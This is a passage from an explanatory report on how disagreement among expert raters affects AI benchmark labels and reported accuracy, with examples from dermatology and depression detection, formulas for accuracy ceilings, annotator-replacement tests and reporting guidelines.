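*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines a larger example from dermatology, in which models identify skin conditions from photographs, with 419 conditions to choose from. Several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. The usual method combines the rankings, keeps the top condition as the correct answer and discards the rest.

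For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but only one put it alone in first place. Two put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. If the benchmark stored only hemangioma, a model whose top three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma would count as correct, though the omission would worry a dermatologist.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, each consistent with the dermatologists' rankings. They scored the models against each set and averaged the results. In at least a quarter of the cases, it was significantly uncertain which condition should rank first. A model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible answers they used, and the usual method typically overestimated accuracy. When models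 had to match the top two or three conditions, their scores dropped sharply and their ranking changed.

Merging the conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained very uncertain. So broad categories don't always remove disagreements that matter. The two Korean psychiatrists also disagreed even on whether the speaker in narrative 15 was depressed.

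These results depend on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. The method has a setting for this trust, and changing it had a large effect on the scores, but no data can show which value is right. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and report results across a range of values. They point out that the usual method also depends on an assumption about the experts, which researchers seldom mention.

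They also separate uncertainty about the raters from uncertainty in the case itself. Asking more dermatologists shows more precisely how opinion is divided, but it doesn't make an ambiguous photograph clearer. Similarly, asking a thousand psychiatrists could establish that 45% of the profession would call narrative 16 depressed, but the speaker's solitude would still be just as hard to interpret.

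A distribution from a few raters is unreliable. If half of all psychiatrists would call a text depressed, three chosen at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Three raters may therefore produce a label of "100% depressed" for a text on which psychiatrists are evenly divided. Asking each rater to mark every grade they could defend would capture some of that uncertainty with fewer raters.

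### Matching the rule to the reason

The strongest argument for a single label is that many disagreements contain no information about the patient. If one psychiatrist grades the past two weeks and another grades the worst of the illness, a split between normal and severe combines answers to two different questions, though it would look like doubt about the speaker's mood. A model trained to reproduce the split would learn the effects of the project's poor instructions. A single label also suits the decisions that models inform, such as whether a clinic should invite somebody for an interview.

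One argument for keeping the disagreement is that a developer can turn a distribution of ratings into a majority label later, but can't recover the distribution from the label. Sylolypavan and colleagues add that some differences between experts may be valid and clinically useful. For example, only one of five psychiatrists might notice that a cheerful story never mentions the present.

Both arguments are right about different disagreements, so it makes sense to find the cause before choosing a rule.

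| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rater missed something | A reader overlooks that the widow minds her grandson | Adjudicate, and record the sentence that settles it |
| Different thresholds | A says moderate and B says severe for narrative 3 | Agree on examples for each grade, or correct for each rater's usual level |
| Different time frames | Narrative 15 | State the period and have everyone grade again |
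| Different rules for bodily symptoms | Fatigue in a man with arthritis | State whether a symptom counts when illness could explain it |
| Indeterminate text | Narrative 16 | Keep the distribution, or the range of grades each rater would defend |

Instructions and calibration should come before averaging, because an average of grades for different periods has no clear meaning. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect the texts themselves. For narrative 15, a clear two-week rule might narrow the grades to normal and mild, and a distribution over those two would be informative.

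Grades alone often don't show why raters disagree. Stutz and colleagues note that experienced raters may keep disagreeing because a case is ambiguous or because the instructions are unclear. A consistent gap between two raters across many texts suggests different thresholds, but a split on a single text could have any of the causes in the table. A project needs the raters' reasons to tell these causes apart.

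### What a dataset should release

The most useful thing to publish is every individual rating. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty entries in image collections, includes all 496,377 votes from its 933 medical crowd workers alongside the combined labels. It combined the votes with a model related to Dawid–Skene that also allows some items to be harder than others. Readers who prefer another method can apply it to the votes themselves. They can also see that some images had 225 votes and others only one, which they couldn't learn from the final labels alone.

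Each rating needs a code for the person who gave it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists, using a public collection in which three dermatologists had reviewed each case. Because the collection did not clearly link each diagnosis to a dermatologist, the researchers had to reconstruct the links and could use only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 were harder than the rest, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists, so the comparison no longer represented the collection.

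Each rater's code can be anonymous, but it should stay the same across the dataset so that others can detect a strict rater. Basic facts about training and experience help too. *AcuityBench* reports its physicians' years of experience and type of hospital, whereas the question about senior consultants in the Glasgow study remains unanswered because the grades were anonymous. With a panel of two or three psychiatrists, even these facts could identify someone, so builders may need to report them in broad bands.

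A benchmark should publish its instructions to raters word for word, including the period to grade, the meaning of each grade and the rule for combining answers. Without a written definition of "mild", readers of the Korean review can't tell whether rater B broke a rule on narrative 13 or followed a different one.

Raters can give short reasons for their grades. A rater could copy the phrase that mattered most, say which period it refers to, and name any missing fact that would change the grade. For narrative 15, one sentence each from A and B was enough to show that they disagreed about time.

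Builders should also report how well the raters agreed before adjudication, with the full table of grades. An adjudicated file has one answer per text, which makes the raters look unanimous. Readers can see how often the first two psychiatrists disagreed in *Ask Before You Diagnose* only because the paper reports their agreement before the senior psychiatrist adjudicated. If builders also marked each adjudicated label, developers could score their models with and without those cases.

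## What disagreement does to a reported accuracy score

Individual ratings also let a developer estimate the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest score they could expect from a perfect model. When a label is wrong, the scoring program counts the right answer as a mistake, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that two psychiatrists sort texts into depressed and normal, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

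Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

The two Korean psychiatrists agreed on 75% of the narratives, which gives a p (the chance that a psychiatrist is right) of about 0.85. A perfect model would therefore match either psychiatrist about 85% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 78% against a psychiatrist's labels, because it would match them when both are right (0.90 × 0.854 = 0.769) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.146 = 0.015). The psychiatrist would be wrong in about six of every ten mismatches.

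| Agreement between two raters | Perfect model's score against one rater | Score of a model that is truly 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 88% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 75% | 85% | 78% |
| 60% | 72% | 68% |

The Korean figures only illustrate the method. With sixteen narratives, the interval for agreement ran from 51% to 90%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 95%. The formula also assumes that the psychiatrists are equally accurate. They would agree just as often if one were always right and the other were right 75% of the time, and a perfect model would then score 100% against the first and 75% against the second. The formula also assumes that every text has one true answer, so it doesn't suit indeterminate texts.

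*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies the same reasoning to a task with three possible answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, which implies that each annotator was right about 84% of the time. The model matched the annotators 60% of the time, and the correction raises this to 69%. As a check, the researchers used the 84% to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction was close to the actual 59%. With only two possible answers, this check would always succeed, because the rate of agreement between pairs determines how often all three agree.

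### When psychiatrists share mistakes

When two psychiatrists make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. In each invented example below, two equally accurate psychiatrists agree on 75% of texts, but the share that both get wrong grows from row to row. The "imitating" model makes the mistakes that the psychiatrists share and no others.

| Texts both psychiatrists get wrong | Each psychiatrist's true accuracy | Perfect model's score | Imitating model's score | Imitating model's true accuracy |
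|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated mistakes) | 85% | 85% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% | 88% | 80% |

In the last row, a model that is wrong about one person in five outscores a perfect model by 20 percentage points. The ceiling applies only to models whose mistakes are unrelated to the psychiatrists'. A model trained on those psychiatrists' labels would probably make some of the same mistakes.

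*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with human labels cannot exceed its true accuracy if, on the texts that the humans got wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, the model must be right on more than half of those texts. The imitating model meets this condition in the second row, where it is right on 56% of the texts that a given psychiatrist got wrong. In the third row it is right on only 38% of them, which fails the condition, and its score overstates its accuracy. Checking the condition requires a separate source of true answers, such as clinical interviews.

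### Agreement between psychiatrists is not the limit

Many developers treat agreement between humans as the highest score a model can reach. Li and colleagues, whose psychiatrists agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.77 to 0.78, wrote that agreement between model and human "would be expected to plateau near this level". They added that agreement with a consensus could be higher.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this belief with simulated annotators. Two annotators sorted cases into two classes based on a single feature, but their decisions were highly random. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new cases, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35. The model had learned the annotators' shared tendency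 without their random variation.

The model's score also exceeded the annotators' agreement in many simulations where the annotators had different thresholds. It could be lower when the annotators relied on information the model lacked, as might happen if psychiatrists watched an interview and the model read only the transcript. Agreement between annotators still helped predict the model's score, which may be why people mistake agreement for a limit on the score.

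The same thing happens with real labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies. In the seven with the lowest human agreement, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.28 on average, while every model except the oldest agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

A formula from the theory of psychological tests shows how much higher a model could go. Reliability here is what an intraclass correlation estimates, the share of variation that reflects real differences between cases. Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation:

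Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model × reliability of the labels)

If the Johns Hopkins psychiatrists' kappa of 0.77 is treated as the reliability of one psychiatrist, a noise-free model that measured the same thing could reach √0.77, or 0.88, with that psychiatrist. Averaging several psychiatrists removes some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters who each have reliability r:

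Reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three psychiatrists, the reliability of the average rating is 2.31 ÷ 2.54 = 0.91, and its square root is 0.95. A fourth psychiatrist whose ratings are equally noisy could expect a correlation of √(0.77 × 0.91) = 0.84 with the average of the first three.

| | With one psychiatrist | With the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free model (expected) | 0.88 | 0.95 |
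| Another psychiatrist (expected) | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o (observed) | At most 0.83 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, GPT-4o agreed with the panel about as well as a fourth psychiatrist would have. That supports the study's conclusion that the model was comparable to a psychiatrist, but it also leaves more room for improvement than a limit of 0.77 would.

The comparison is approximate because weighted kappa is not a correlation. Uto (2026) explains in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that quadratic-weighted kappa falls below the correlation when two sets of scores differ in their average or spread. A model that ranks patients perfectly but grades everyone a step too high would have a lower kappa as a result.

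Uto derived expected scores for a perfect model and for a model as noisy as a single human. The table shows the average of each for two collections of student essays, in which two people scored every essay, and the results of the strongest published model Uto lists for each collection.

| Essay collection | Kappa between two humans | Model as noisy as one human | Perfect model | Published model |
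|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The published models used slightly different scores or data, so their results are not strictly comparable with the other columns. But both scored above the agreement between humans and well below the ceiling. The gap between human agreement and the ceiling is wider where the humans agree less. Uto also warns that the real ceiling may be lower if raters share a bias, because averaging doesn't remove it.

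The formula for a single human closely matched the data in at least one direct test. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of spoken fluency from 80 trained raters. Averaging that many ratings removed nearly all the noise, and the ceiling was 0.99. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

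Ceilings are much less certain when reliability is low. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges with workers' ratings, the estimated reliability of the average rating for an occupation was 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. The reported margin of error would put the ceiling between about 0.14 and 0.40. The paper describes its figure as dependent on assumptions and not as a universal limit.

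### Agreeing more is not the same as judging better

A model can agree with psychiatrists more than they agree with one another because its ratings are less noisy. A psychiatrist may rate the same text differently when tired, but a model can be set up to give nearly the same answer every time. That consistency is useful, but it doesn't make the model better at judging depression. If all the psychiatrists read too much into painful memories, a model that consistently makes the same mistake will agree with them very well.

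The same caution applies to agreement between models, which can be higher than their agreement with psychiatrists. Li and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and Llama 4, but Llama 4's kappa with individual psychiatrists was only 0.50 to 0.68.

The choice of human raters can matter even more than noise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so the groups were apparently judging different things, a problem that correcting for noise would not have revealed.

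The scores of GPT-4o and DepressLLM also changed with the reference standard. A ceiling on those scores would change too, so one calculated from two colleagues' agreement applies only to psychiatrists like them.

### What AUC leaves out

Many studies of depression detection report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them leaves it unchanged. For example, if one model scores every person six points higher than another model does, the two models have the same AUC.

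| Person | PHQ-8 score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 21 |

Persons 4 and 5 are above the cutoff of 10 on the PHQ-8. Both models score them higher than everyone else, so both models have an AUC of 1, and a clinic comparing the models by AUC would see no difference. But at a cutoff of 10, the first model flags only those two people, while the second flags four of the five.

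Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured how much this matters by running 11 openly available language models on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Lin used five wordings of the instructions and gave the model either the whole conversation or only the participant's words. The model answered with digits or with letters in one of two orders, and it either rated the eight PHQ-8 symptoms separately or gave a single total. Lin then turned its answers into a score in one of two ways. Each of the 880 resulting combinations counted as one "rater". A score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen, and 30% of the participants scored that high on their own questionnaires.

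AUC ranged from 0.34, worse than guessing, to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. The share of participants flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Two typical raters, one using Qwen2.5 7B and the other Mistral 7B, had nearly the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom would screen positive on the PHQ-8, the first rater would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the second would flag 80 and miss one.

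A rater's average overestimation of PHQ-8 scores almost completely explained how many people it flagged. Near the middle of the range, a rater flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of overestimation. Lin points out that the two figures would be partly related anyway, because both are calculated from the same scores.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Counting every component that involved participants, such as models disagreeing about particular people, raised their share to only 31%. The result was not entirely due to unusual settings, because the choice of model still explained three times as much variation as the participants did with one neutral wording and answer format.

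Some trivial choices had large effects. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Telling a model to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported lowered the share by 27 points.

Lin also found that two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants. About 38 of those 40 percentage points came from raters flagging different numbers of people, which is a level difference. Lin then had each rater flag the same number of people, choosing those it scored highest. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 that used the models' full range of answer probabilities still disagreed on 18% of participants. Because of these case-specific differences, two raters referring the same number of people would refer some different people.

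### Recalibrating with forty people

Differences in how readily raters flag depression are easier to correct. Lin used 40 participants with PHQ-8 scores to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, then adjusted each rater's cutoff so that the rater flagged about as many of the 40 as the questionnaire did. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 participants instead of 40 did not reduce the disagreement further.

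An accuracy of 75% is only five percentage points better than calling everybody normal, which would have scored 70% on this sample. One of the other recalibration methods reduced disagreement to 16%, but the median rater then found only 42% of the people who had screened positive.

Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory and got very similar results. Raters again disagreed on 40% of participants, and recalibration reduced this to 21%. But corrections based on the first interviews did not always work on the new ones. Subtracting each rater's earlier average error reduced the median share of participants flagged from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had screened positive on the questionnaire. So a clinic would need labelled data from its own patients to check a cutoff.

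Another option is to refer people to a human when the raters disagree. With recalibrated raters, Lin tried keeping only participants on whom at least 80% of raters agreed. The majority decision was right for 86% of them, compared with 78% of all participants. However, this excluded nearly half of the people who had screened positive but only about a fifth of the others, so the rule would save clinicians little time on the patients who most need it.

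No clinicians rated the transcripts, so these results don't show that language models disagree more than psychiatrists do. The models were also small by current standards and answered without written reasoning. Larger models in the study ranked people better, but the number of people they flagged still depended heavily on the settings. Lin added the recalibration and equal-number analyses after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory. The PHQ-8's weaknesses as a standard don't affect how often the raters disagreed with one another.

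### Comparing models and psychiatrists on equal terms

A psychiatrist whose own grades are part of the average has an unfair advantage over a model. With a reliability of 0.77, each Johns Hopkins psychiatrist could expect a correlation of about 0.92 with the average of all three, compared with 0.84 for an equally good rater whose grades weren't included. Comparing both the psychiatrist and the model with only the other psychiatrists removes this advantage.

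Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. For severity grades, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one psychiatrist. For each text, calculate how many of the remaining psychiatrists the model matches, and how many the omitted psychiatrist matches.
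2. Count the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the omitted psychiatrist, and the share on which the psychiatrist did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the psychiatrist's share minus a margin, which allows for the model being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every psychiatrist, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

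Suppose psychiatrist A grades a text as mild, while psychiatrists B and C and the model grade it as moderate. When A is left out, the model matches both remaining psychiatrists and A matches neither, so the model scores higher. When B is left out, the model and B each match C but not A, so they tie. Leaving out C also produces a tie.

Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for experts. With that margin and enough texts, a model could pass if it did at least as well as a psychiatrist on 70% of texts while the psychiatrist did at least as well as the model on 88%. That may be acceptable for sorting a large archive, but it is lenient for a decision about someone's care. Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible result on the test, so a model that shares the majority's mistakes would do well.

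On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed, though some passes needed examples in the prompt. Results also varied within datasets. In one, experts rated the emotional support chatbots gave to queer young people, and every model failed on four of the ten aspects, often those that needed more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. The six models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

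*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same annotators label every text. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. With three labels per text, the model passes by default if the evidence shows that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for a model to preserve.

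The Johns Hopkins study, with three psychiatrists and 77 notes, meets the minimum for the original test. The Korean review does not, because removing one of its two psychiatrists would leave only one for comparison.

With enough clinicians, researchers can show where a model ranks among them, as Lenz and colleagues did for GPT-5.1. On the depression interview, the model was 81% accurate, better than about 54% of the clinicians, who averaged 79% and ranged from 36% to 89%. Without those scores for comparison, 81% might look mediocre. Across all three interviews, the model was at the 64th percentile. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would rank among experienced psychiatrists.

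### Adjusting the score for disagreement

The accuracy ceiling can make a model's score understate its performance, but scoring against a majority label can also overstate it, because the model gets full credit for an answer that a minority of psychiatrists would reject every time.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed an early way to correct accuracy scores for annotator disagreement. They estimated how consistently each annotator would answer the same question, used this to separate each person's stable opinion from noise, and compared the model's predictions with those stable opinions. By this measure, AUC on a comment toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

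Having psychiatrists grade some texts twice, a month apart, would help separate noise from real differences of opinion. If two psychiatrists grade a text differently and one of them later changes their grade from mild to moderate, the original disagreement may have been noise. If both repeat their grades, they probably hold different views, and a model can't match both.

More recent methods also keep the disagreement between annotators when they compare models. *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that its approach produced steadier rankings than majority voting when annotators disagreed a lot, but made little difference when they mostly agreed. A developer can therefore check how much annotators agree before deciding whether a more complicated method is worthwhile.

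### What reporting guidelines cover

STARD-AI is one of two recent guidelines that apply to studies of this kind. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. According to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, the guideline has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four revised from the 2015 version. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, completed by another study team, gives the wording of the first few. Under two of these, a study should report at least one measure of accuracy in its title or abstract, and should state the test's intended use and how it would fit into existing practice.

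*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for health care. It emphasizes transparency, human oversight and separate reporting of performance on each task.

An abstract that gives "84% accuracy" would satisfy the STARD-AI item on accuracy, but readers would still not know whose judgment the model matched, how often the experts agreed, or what a perfect model could have scored. Reporting these details would take only a few more sentences.

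### A full accuracy report

This invented report shows how a study of a model like DepressLLM could present its results:

> We drew 341 narratives at random from the test set, and three psychiatrists from hospitals that had no part in building the model graded each speaker's depression over the two weeks before the recording. They did not see the questionnaire scores, the model's answers or each other's grades. At least two psychiatrists marked 41 narratives as having too little information, though they still gave their best grade, and we report those separately. On the other 300, with mild, moderate and severe combined as "depressed", the model matched the majority grade 84% of the time (95% interval 79% to 88%). Answering "normal" every time would have scored 74%. The model found 56 of the 78 speakers the majority graded depressed and wrongly flagged 26 of the 222 others, with an AUC of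 0.87. It matched the majority on 87% of the 210 narratives where all three psychiatrists agreed and on 78% of the 90 where they were split. On average, two psychiatrists agreed with each other on 80% of the narratives (kappa 0.52), and the model agreed with an individual psychiatrist on 78%. If the psychiatrists' mistakes are unrelated, a perfect model would match the majority about 96% of the time. These results use the first of five prompt wordings we chose in advance. Across all five, the model flagged between 22% and 35% of speakers, and two wordings gave different answers for 12% of speakers on average. The model's answers matched a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5 for 70% of speakers. We did not interview the speakers, so these results do not show how often the model would agree with a clinical diagnosis.

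By the same formula as before, 80% agreement implies that each psychiatrist is right about 89% of the time and that the majority of three is right about 96% of the time. The model's 84% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 87%, slightly below that of a single psychiatrist. But if all three psychiatrists misread the same 10% of narratives, a perfect model could match the majority on at most 90% of all narratives.
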